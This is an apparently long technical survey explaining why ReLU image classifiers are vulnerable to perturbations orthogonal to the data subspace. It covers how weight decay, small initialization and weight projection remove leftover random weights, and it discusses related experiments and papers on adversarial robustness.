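Weight decay adds the penalty ½λ Σ ‖w_i‖² to the loss, which adds λw_i to the gradient for neuron i. The rest of the gradient lies in P, so only the penalty affects the orthogonal weights. A step of size η changes ŵ_i to ŵ_i − ηλŵ_i, and after T steps

ŵ_i(T) = (1 − ηλ)^T ŵ_i(0).

The orthogonal weights keep their random directions and all shrink by the same factor. They still have no influence on the part of training that takes place in P, because the squared length of w_i is the sum of the squared lengths of its two parts. So the earlier proof applies with β = (1 − ηλ)^T/√d, and with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16),

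‖g‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)^T √(2kℓ/(md)).

The square root is at most √2, so if (1 − ηλ)^T is at most 1/√(2d), the steepness is at most 1/√d, the same guarantee as before.

Taking logarithms shows that this requires about log(2d)/(2ηλ) steps. A step size of 0.1 and a penalty of λ = 0.0005 give ηλ = 5 × 10^(−5), so with d = 784 the network needs about 74,000 steps. That is 158 passes through the 60,000 MNIST training images in batches of 128, which is long but feasible. The dimension has little effect, since photographs with 224 × 224 pixels need about 126,000 steps, but halving λ doubles the number of steps.

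Weight decay increases the orthogonal distance to the boundary much faster than growth in the outputs alone. For the earlier training points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a step size of 1 and no penalty, the orthogonal distance from (1, 1) to the boundary is about 10 after 1,000 steps. With λ = 0.005, the orthogonal weights shrink by a factor of 150 over the same period, and the distance is about 840.

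The optimizer matters too. AdamW, a version of Adam, shrinks the weights in a separate operation instead of adding the penalty to the loss. *Subspace Networks* (2025) shows that if AdamW's updates eventually stay within a subspace, the weight components orthogonal to that subspace decay exponentially. But that subspace may differ from P. In the earlier example with data on the line y = 2x, the updates stay on the line along (1, 1), so the remaining weights still have a component orthogonal to P. Adding the penalty to the loss avoids this problem if training converges, because the points where the gradient vanishes don't depend on the optimizer.

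### Where penalized training ends

At such a stationary point, the two parts of the gradient cancel:

w_i = (1/λ) Σ s_j a_ij y_j u_i x_j, summed over the training inputs.

Each w_i is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in P and ŵ_i is exactly zero. This holds for finite weights, whereas the maximum-margin limit gave the same conclusion only for weights that grow without bound.

For the two-point example, the equation reduces to λq = 1/(1 + e^q), where q is the output at (1, 1). The output settles at 3.9 for λ = 0.005, 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and 0.4 for λ = 1. The network is always a multiple of network A, so its boundary is perpendicular to the line, and the penalty only lowers the outputs. If the output layer is also trained with the same penalty, then for λ above about 0.71 the only stationary point has all weights at zero.

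The stationarity condition can also be used to reconstruct training data. In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) start from its general form, which holds for any differentiable loss, and search for inputs and coefficients that reproduce a network's trained weights. The inputs they find include recognizable training images. For certain penalty strengths, weight decay increased the number and quality of the reconstructions and made it possible to recover images from a convolutional network, which earlier work had not done. Weights made only of training inputs have no random part for an attacker to exploit, but they may reveal more about the training set.

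### From one gradient to a safe distance

The bounds on g describe the slope at a single input, and neurons that switch on along the way could make the network steeper. A short argument covers every orthogonal perturbation z at once. Let b_i = w_i · x_0 as before. Then

N(x_0 + z) − N(x_0) = Σ u_i (ReLU(b_i + ŵ_i · z) − ReLU(b_i)).

ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so each bracket is at most |ŵ_i · z| in absolute value. Every |u_i| is 1/√m, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of m numbers is at most √m times the square root of the sum of their squares. The factors of √m cancel:

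|N(x_0 + z) − N(x_0)| ≤ √(Σ (ŵ_i · z)²) ≤ s‖z‖.

Here s is the largest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the ŵ_i, which is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. An orthogonal perturbation must have length at least |N(x_0)|/s to change the label at x_0, whichever neurons switch on or off.

For independent Gaussian weights, s is close to β(√m + √ℓ). The table gives the safe distance for an output of 1 when d = 784 and ℓ = 752.

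| Width m | s, standard initialization | Safe distance | Safe distance with β = 1/(d√2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.47 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

At width 1,000, the guaranteed distance for standard initialization is about a third of the first-order estimate of 1.4. With the smaller initial weights, the guaranteed distance is two thirds of the input's length of 28.

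The guarantee gets weaker as the width grows, even though the typical gradient does not grow. Some of this weakening is unavoidable. In the earlier example with half of the neurons exactly at the threshold, the output changed by about 0.2‖z‖√(m/d), which grows with the width at the same rate as s in very wide networks. A small gradient at x_0 is therefore weaker evidence of robustness in a very wide network than in a narrow one.

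Weight decay multiplies s by exactly (1 − ηλ)^T, so for a given output the safe distance grows exponentially with the number of steps. We can also compute s from the trained weights and P, without assuming anything about the initialization. If the output layer was trained, we multiply s by the Euclidean norm of the output weight vector. For a deeper network with one output, a bound by He, Tsai and Ward replaces this norm with the product of the later layers' largest singular values.

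### Removing the orthogonal weights altogether

Someone who knows P doesn't need to shrink the orthogonal weights gradually. Replacing each trained w_i with w_i − ŵ_i, its projection onto P, makes them exactly zero. For any x in P and any z in P⊥,

(w_i − ŵ_i) · (x + z) = w_i · x,

so the new network's output at x + z equals the old network's output at x. Nothing changes on P, including the accuracy, the loss and the margin, and no orthogonal perturbation of any length can change a label. Applied to network B, whose first weight vector is (−3, 5)/√2, the projection gives (1, 1)/√2, which is network A.

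Projecting the weights has the same effect as projecting every input onto P before the network receives it. Melamed and colleagues mention several experimental defences that similarly project inputs onto an estimate of a curved data manifold.

With plain gradient descent, removing the orthogonal weights before training has the same effect as removing them afterward, because they never influence the other weights. Small initialization is therefore a less targeted version of this removal, since it also shrinks the weights inside P. The smaller orthogonal weights provide all of its benefit against orthogonal perturbations, while the smaller weights inside P cause the slow start and early alignment. Weight decay is also untargeted, since it penalizes the weights that fit the data too.

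Finding P is simple if the data lie in it, because a standard matrix decomposition of the training inputs gives a basis. But real images have small components in many more directions, and projecting them away may discard information the classifier needs.

### Experiments with a handful of points

Melamed and colleagues compared ordinary training with training from smaller initial weights and training with weight decay, using datasets small enough to plot. The theorems do not cover the networks in these experiments, because the networks have biases and all their layers are trained. We calculated the number of steps in the table from each experiment's step size and weight decay penalty.

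| Data | Hidden width | Initial weights divided by | λ | Steps for decay to cut ŵ_i to a third | Margin when training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points on the line y = x, two layers | 100 | 3 | 0.005 | 11,000 | 0.3 |
| The same 7 points, five layers | 100 | 3 | 0.01 | 5,500 | 0.3 |
| 25 points on the plane z = 0, two layers | 400 | 3 | 0.005 | 4,400 | 0.1 |
| 25 points on the plane z = 0.5, two layers | 4,000 | 3.5 (first layer only) | 0.8 | 690 | 0.3 |

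With ordinary training, the boundary passed close to the points in the orthogonal direction, and both remedies moved it much further away. For the 25 points at z = 0 and for the five-layer network, the boundary became almost perpendicular to the data. For the points at z = 0.5, Melamed and colleagues chose settings with a weaker effect so that the boundary would fit in the picture.

Stopping at a fixed margin makes the comparison fairer, because a network can't look more robust just by having larger outputs on the margin. But a margin of 0.3 is tiny. The logistic loss there is still 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a network that outputs zero. Further training would have moved the boundary away even without a remedy, so the pictures show the contrast at a very early stage. They also cover only two or three dimensions and give no measured distances.

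The points at z = 0.5 span all three dimensions, so the argument that the stationary weights lie in P doesn't rule out a weight on z. But the weight on z is still zero if the penalty applies to the weights and not to the biases. At a stationary point, the gradient for neuron i's bias is zero, so the coefficients s_j a_ij y_j u_i add up to zero. The neuron's input weights are, up to scale, a combination of the inputs with these coefficients. Because the coefficients add up to zero, this is a combination of differences between inputs, which all lie parallel to the plane. The same reasoning applies to any flat data surface, wherever it lies.

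### What the penalty does to the fit

He, Tsai and Ward had already stated that a suitable penalty makes the orthogonal weights decay to zero in ReLU networks of any depth. They also measured how the penalty affects the fit. Their inputs had three coordinates with data and two that were always zero, and the target was the sum of sin(πx) over the three data coordinates. They initialized every first-layer weight on the two empty coordinates to 1, then trained on 5,000 points for 100 passes. To measure stability, they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the empty coordinates and recorded the average squared change in the output.

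The output changed less as λ increased, but training and test loss both went up. They conclude that λ has to balance stability against the quality of the fit.

Their training settings probably make the trade-off look worse than it has to be. They trained for 10,000 steps with batches of 50, and the step size fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. With the penalty as they write it, λ times the sum of squared weights, we calculate that the orthogonal weights shrank only to about 60% of their starting size for λ = 0.005 and to 36% for λ = 0.01. The penalty was worsening the fit long before the orthogonal weights had disappeared. A longer run with a smaller penalty would shrink them just as much and distort the fit less.

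He, Tsai and Ward write in the same paper that their lemma and this experiment indicate that weight decay may reduce the reliability of a ReLU classifier, at least when the data manifold is nearly flat. This is puzzling because, if reliability means stability under orthogonal perturbations, both the lemma and the experiment suggest that weight decay increases it. The remark makes sense only if it refers to the higher loss on the data, or if "reduce" is a mistake.

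Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove for linear networks that training with weight decay can fit the data well and remove the orthogonal weights in the same run. The networks learn to recover a signal from a smaller number of measurements. The signals all lie in an unknown subspace, so the measurements, which are the network's inputs, lie in a subspace too. In the first phase of training, the error on the training data falls quickly to a level set by the weight decay strength λ. In the second, the error stays near that level while the part of the network that acts on directions outside the subspace shrinks geometrically. The shrinking takes on the order of log(width)/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate.

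In the experiments with a three-layer network, the final relative error on the training data was about 10λ. Making the weight decay λ ten times smaller therefore reduces the error about tenfold, but training takes about ten times as long.

Laus and colleagues also compare the effect of noisy measurements with and without weight decay. For signals with 200 coordinates in a five-dimensional subspace, and 100 measurements of each, the error in the recovered signal is at most about 2.2 times the noise level with weight decay and at least about 11.5 times without it, leaving out constants and the small error from the fit. These bounds concern random noise, and an attacker could do more damage to the network trained without weight decay. They also tried one network with a ReLU layer, on data from three such subspaces. Weight decay again made it more robust to noise, though they have no theorem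 for that case.

Weight decay has a longer history as a defence. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) revisited a well-known linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. When an attacker could change every pixel by a quarter of its range, the original classifier mislabelled 99% of the test images, and their version, trained with weight decay, mislabelled 59%. On unaltered images, their version had an error rate of 4%, compared with 1.6% for the original.

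The penalty doesn't explain all of this improvement. Training started from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and that starting point alone accounted for 39 of the 40 percentage points. From random initial weights, a much stronger penalty brought the error under attack down to 64%. Both methods give weights close to zero near the border of the image, where the pixels hardly vary and the data barely constrain the weights. But the attack could change any pixel, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from those low-variance directions.

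### Initialization in other architectures

Other work links initial weights to robustness without assuming that the data lie in a subspace. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, bound how much a perturbation of length ε can change the output of a deep network after t passes of training. The bound is ε times a product over the layers, with one factor per layer:

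2^t ‖W_0‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W_*‖.

W_0 is the layer's initial weight matrix, and W_* is the matrix that training converges towards. Smaller initial weights lower the bound, but only down to the second term, and after 100 passes each factor contains a multiplier of 2^100, or about 10^30. Ennadir and colleagues note that a number close to 1 can replace the 2 when the steps are small. An upper bound that grows with training doesn't prove that networks become less robust as they train.

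They also give a version in which the influence of the initial weights fades. It assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction of weight space, with curvature between μ and M. The factor in front of ‖W_0‖ then becomes (1 − μ/M)^t. Data in a subspace violate this assumption because the loss is flat along the orthogonal weights. Adding weight decay gives the loss a curvature of λ in those directions. With μ = λ and a step size of η = 1/M, the factor is (1 − ηλ)^t, which is the rate at which the orthogonal weights shrink.

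Their experiments mostly used graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using its links and each node's features. They attacked these classifiers on two citation networks of scientific papers by altering up to 40% of the links. The attacks were more successful when the initial weights had a larger variance, with a difference of 5 to 15 percentage points for the larger attacks. Accuracy under attack rose early in training and then fell, while accuracy on clean data levelled off.

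They also compared four common initialization methods on an ordinary network trained on MNIST. All four gave similar accuracy on clean images, but under a moderate attack the best and worst differed by about 60 percentage points. Frozen weights are only one possible explanation, because the attacks weren't restricted to directions orthogonal to the data and the methods differ in more than the size of the initial weights.

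In deep networks, even a modest change in the initial scale can matter, because it compounds from layer to layer. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove that when the weights stay close to their starting values, greater depth improves average robustness with LeCun initialization but reduces it with He initialization. In a layer with n inputs, LeCun initialization gives each weight a variance of 1/n, and He initialization gives it a variance of 2/n. The initial weights therefore differ in scale only by a factor of √2, which was unimportant in a two-layer network but compounds to a factor of 32 over ten layers.

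## How much of the vulnerability of image classifiers does this explain?

Frozen weights clearly matter when researchers first project the images onto a subspace. For ordinary images, the existing experiments don't separate frozen weights from other causes, and some findings need a different explanation.

### The dimpled manifold model

The theory grew out of an observation about trained classifiers. In their Dimpled Manifold Model, Shamir and Melamed proposed that training has two phases. In the "clinging" phase, the decision boundary quickly moves very close to the surface that contains the images. In the slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary bends slightly so that each training image ends up on the correct side.

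In the dimpled manifold account, a steep change in output perpendicular to the data surface helps the network separate the classes, because shallow dimples in the decision boundary are then enough. In the theorems of Melamed and colleagues, this steepness is left over from initialization and does not affect how well the network fits the data.

Shamir and Melamed plotted both phases for two-layer networks with m = 4,000 hidden neurons, trained on points along a line or in a plane. They fixed the output weights at +1 or −1 rather than ±1/√m, which makes the untrained network about 63 times as steep. Moderate outputs are enough to fit the labels, so the extra steepness helps put the decision boundary close to the data.

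They also trained ResNet50, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average distance from the test images to the boundary. This distance was small at the start, fell rapidly during the first few passes through the data, and then fluctuated without falling further. This matches the two phases, but frozen weights don't explain it. A convolutional layer's input patches almost certainly leave none of its weights frozen, and in the two-layer theory the boundary moves away as the outputs grow.

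Yannic Kilcher disagreed with the model in a video review from June 2021. He proposed an alternative that he called the "Stretchy Feature Model" and published code for a replication.

### Are real perturbations perpendicular to the data?

To measure this, Shamir and Melamed estimated the image surface with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. They changed each number in the code slightly and recorded how the reconstruction changed, which gave them a set of directions along the surface. They then attacked classifiers by repeatedly moving an image along the input gradient, and compared the length of each perturbation with the length of its component along the surface.

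They also ran attacks that could move only along the surface or only perpendicular to it. The last two columns give the average lengths of these perturbations relative to unrestricted ones.

| Dataset | Surface dimensions | Total length ÷ part along surface, random direction | The same ratio, adversarial perturbation | Attack along surface | Attack perpendicular to surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
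| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

The perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the surface, but so is almost any direction in a high-dimensional space. They were more perpendicular than a random direction only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST they were much less perpendicular than a random direction.

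The attack lengths add little to this, because those along the surface and those perpendicular to it are both close to what the gradient ratios predict for a linear classifier. If a linear classifier's input gradient is R times as long as the gradient's part along the surface, then compared with the shortest unrestricted perturbation, the shortest one along the surface is R times as long and the shortest perpendicular one is 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times as long. The measured ratios of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 therefore predict perpendicular attacks of 1.04, 1.02 and 1.02 times the unrestricted length.

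So attacks work better when they leave the surface mainly because so many directions are perpendicular to it, not because the network is unusually steep in each one. From the MNIST ratio, we calculate that the average squared slope per direction was nearly four times as large along the surface as perpendicular to it. The MNIST classifier was also the most likely to have frozen weights, because it was fully connected and trained using SGD with too little weight decay to shrink them much.

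The estimated surfaces are also imprecise. The average CIFAR-10 reconstruction was 7.9 units from its original, while an unrestricted perturbation 0.30 units long was enough to change the label. For ImageNet, the corresponding distances were 39 and 0.15. The mean squared errors in the same paper imply closer reconstructions, at distances of about 0.55 and 3.9, but these are still larger than the perturbations. So we don't really know which directions stay on the surface at the scale of the perturbations.

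The pictures are more persuasive. Perturbations along the surface often made meaningful visible changes, such as shortening a plane's wings so that it looked like a bird, while the perpendicular ones looked like faint noise. On ImageNet, even the perturbations along the surface were generally too small to notice.

### Attacks on images projected onto a subspace

Melamed and colleagues avoided having to estimate a surface by making the data lie exactly in a subspace. One dataset consisted of random points from a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space. The other was MNIST, projected onto its 32 directions of greatest variance. They trained three-layer networks with standard initialization, except that they divided the initial first-layer weights by a factor that varied between runs. They attacked 200 randomly chosen points from each dataset with perturbations restricted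 to P, restricted to P⊥, or unrestricted.

Dividing the initial weights by a larger factor increased the perturbation length needed in P⊥ and for the unrestricted attack, but had almost no effect on the length needed within P. This is the most direct evidence that leftover weights cause vulnerability in trained networks, and it extends beyond the two-layer networks covered by the theorems.

A first-order estimate shows how the three attacks are related. Let D_P and D_⊥ be the distances an attacker needs within P and within P⊥. The squared lengths of the gradient's two parts add up, so the unrestricted distance D satisfies

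1/D² = 1/D_P² + 1/D_⊥².

If D_P is 4 and D_⊥ is 1.4, then D is 1.3. Making the frozen weights ten times smaller raises D_⊥ to 14 but D only to 3.8. No further reduction can raise D above 4, because the unrestricted attack can always use a perturbation of length 4 within P.

The frozen weights do not affect attacks within P, so removing them does not prevent errors there, such as those that Vardi and colleagues proved can occur in maximum-margin networks.

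It is unclear how much the frozen weights matter for unmodified MNIST, because the original images have many small but nonzero components in the other 752 directions.

### How many dimensions do images have?

Haldar and colleagues used three methods to estimate the intrinsic dimension of several image datasets. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways an image can change while staying on the data surface. One method, local principal component analysis (PCA), finds the main directions of variation among neighbouring images. The other two use distances to nearest neighbours.

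| Images | Input dimension | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 28 | 32 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 × 64 pixels | 12,288 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| The same, 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 22 | 30 |
| The same, 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 23 | 31 |

Estimates of intrinsic dimension differ by a factor of about three between methods, and even whether MNIST or CIFAR-10 has the higher dimension depends on the method. But all the estimates are far below the input dimension, and they hardly change with resolution.

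These numbers estimate intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than the dimension of P. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but if it bends enough, its points can span the whole space and leave no weights frozen. For MNIST, a linear subspace needs 153 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, about ten times the nearest-neighbour estimates.

### Adding a grey border

Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits to increase the input dimension without changing the images' content, then trained convolutional networks on them. A border three pixels wide enlarges an image from 28 × 28 to 34 × 34 pixels, which adds 372 dimensions (the published formula gives 42). The distances between images stay the same.

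As the border got wider, the Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool the networks fell and then levelled off. The networks also became less robust to attacks with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. The results for these per-pixel attacks were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a comparable dataset of clothing images.

In a fully connected network, such a border would leave 371 of the 372 new directions frozen. Every border pixel has the same constant value, so training changes all of a neuron's border weights by the same amount. But a convolutional layer applies the same small filters everywhere, so the border adds no first-layer weights. Frozen directions could still appear in a later fully connected layer if it receives separate features from each position. The features from inside the border are the same for every training image, so most directions of the weights on them stay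 random.

The steepness formula also predicts only a small effect. If we take P to have 153 dimensions before adding the border, a three-pixel border raises ℓ/d from 0.80 to 0.87, which shortens the orthogonal perturbation by about 4%. Even an infinitely wide border would shorten it by only about 10%. A larger drop would need another explanation. Attacking only the border pixels would be a cleaner test, because a change there shouldn't affect the label.

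The per-pixel results also have a simpler explanation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* pointed out that many tiny changes, each within the limit for a single pixel, can add up to a large change in a linear model's output. With more pixels, the attacker can make a larger total perturbation. This argument doesn't require the data to lie in a subspace.

### Changing the resolution

Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50, to distinguish dogs from churches at the three resolutions in the table. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained on higher-resolution images were more vulnerable when the attacker could change each pixel by a fixed amount.

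Unlike adding a border, raising the resolution spreads the same objects over more pixels, adds fine detail, and makes each filter cover a smaller part of an object. Going from 64 to 320 pixels per side also multiplies the Euclidean length of the largest allowed perturbation by five.

But more pixels don't necessarily make a classifier more vulnerable. Suppose a classifier averages each 5 × 5 block of the larger image and then applies the 64-pixel classifier. Each average can change by no more than the limit for a single pixel, so the combined classifier is exactly as robust as the smaller one. The extra vulnerability must therefore come from how the trained network uses the additional pixels.

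Frozen first-layer weights are an unlikely cause, because ResNet18 has the same number of filter weights at every resolution. Some weight components may still receive only weak gradients, because patches of a high-resolution photograph vary less in their finest details. But Haldar and colleagues trained these networks with Adam, which speeds up learning when gradients are small.

These experiments support the broader claim that input size affects robustness. Haldar and colleagues call the gap between the intrinsic and input dimensions the root cause of off-manifold attacks, but neither experiment varies the initial weights. When they varied those weights in simulations, robustness improved only slightly.

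### A seven-dimensional subspace

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) studied a convolutional network with 99.48% accuracy on MNIST. Perturbations of up to 10% of an image's length reduced its accuracy by 28.01 percentage points. Removing each perturbation's components in a particular seven-dimensional subspace cut the reduction to 9.20 points, while removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.42 points. These results do not necessarily locate the vulnerability precisely.

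So about two thirds of the successful attacks stopped working. Removing seven random directions out of 784 also stopped about 9% of the successful attacks, although it shortens a typical perturbation by less than half a percent. Many perturbations had evidently only just crossed the boundary, so the two-thirds figure doesn't mean that two thirds of each perturbation lay in the subspace.

It is also unsurprising that a few directions matter so much for a single image. The network has ten outputs, and the label depends only on the differences between them. Nine gradients describe how those differences change to first order, so only the part of a perturbation that lies in a subspace of at most nine dimensions has a first-order effect on them. This is true wherever the data lie.

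Johnson and Rim compute a different subspace for each image, using the network's weights and the neurons' activity. At each layer, they take the difference between the neurons' values after and before ReLU, and carry it back to the input through the weight matrices of the earlier layers. In a two-layer network without biases, this gives a single direction,

Σ |w_i · x| w_i, summed over the inactive neurons.

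This formula does not require the direction to be orthogonal to the data or aligned with the directions of high variance. For an untrained network with 1,000 neurons, d = 784, ℓ = 752 and an input x of length 28, we calculate that about 60% of the vector's squared length lies in P⊥. Most of the rest lies along x.

Johnson and Rim don't compare their subspaces with the variance of the images, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the frozen-weight explanation. Their adversarial images look like digits drawn in pencil and then smudged, which weakly suggests that the perturbations at least partly follow the strokes rather than just adding noise to the background.

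### Perturbations that fool several networks

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes in its review of adversarial examples that a perturbation that fools one network can often fool another. Frozen weights can't easily explain this.

Two networks initialized independently have independent frozen weights. In the earlier example with d = 784 and ℓ = 752, an orthogonal perturbation of length 1.4 can cancel an output of 1 in the network it targets. In a second network, the same perturbation would typically change the output by only 0.69 × 1.4/√752, or about 0.035. Perturbations that transfer between networks must therefore depend on something both networks have learned, or on some other property they share.

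A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is even harder to explain this way. Shamir and Melamed describe a simplified version with two classes, cats and guacamole. The experimenters use one network to turn each cat image into an adversarial example that the network labels guacamole, and each guacamole image into one it labels cat. They then train a second network only on these altered images with the wrong labels, yet it correctly labels a significant share of unaltered test images.

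If the perturbations were orthogonal to P, they would contain no information about unaltered images. A maximum-margin linear classifier trained on two altered points, x + z and −x − z, with their labels swapped, would mislabel both x and −x. Shamir and Melamed suggest that the second network's boundary instead stays close to the shifted images and bends only halfway back, which would leave the original images on the correct side. They still list transfer between different networks as the main open problem for their model.

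### Weights that learn too slowly

*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* offers a different explanation, in which gradient descent learns some weights slowly rather than not at all. It uses "off-manifold" for directions in which the data vary little but still contain useful detail. If the high-variance directions can't separate the classes, robustness depends on learning from these small variations, which may take gradient descent too long. In linear regression, for example, learning along a direction with a thousandth of the variance takes about a thousand times as long.

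The paper proves results for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In experiments, robustness improved greatly with long training and with second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss to speed up learning along slow directions. Batch normalization, a common way of rescaling a network's internal values, reduced these gains.

Longer training could help under either explanation, since it also increases the outputs. Second-order methods are a better test because they can speed up changes to a weight with a small gradient but not to one whose gradient is exactly zero. The remedies also differ, because shrinking a leftover random weight is harmless, while shrinking a weight that training is slowly moving toward a useful value could make the classifier worse.

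### Evidence from newer networks

Other recent work supports the idea that networks are unreliable away from their data, but does not identify frozen weights as the reason. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli estimate that the images a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, while natural images of a class fill about 20. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the network confidently mislabels.

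In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues compare vision and language models trained on adversarial examples. They argue that off-manifold examples improve robustness and on-manifold examples improve generalization. This concerns what networks learn from such examples and doesn't explain why they were vulnerable originally.

Two other studies focus on the network's internal representations. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, improve robustness by training each layer to group images of the same class. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, strengthen attacks by pushing internal representations towards directions that the next weight matrix shrinks almost to zero. Neither study measures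 whether the input perturbations are orthogonal to the training images.

None of these studies tests whether shrinking or removing the leftover weights of a modern classifier improves its robustness. Many such classifiers may have no exactly frozen first-layer weights to remove. Vision transformers typically apply the same first-layer weights to every patch of an image, so the earlier point about convolutional networks also applies to them.
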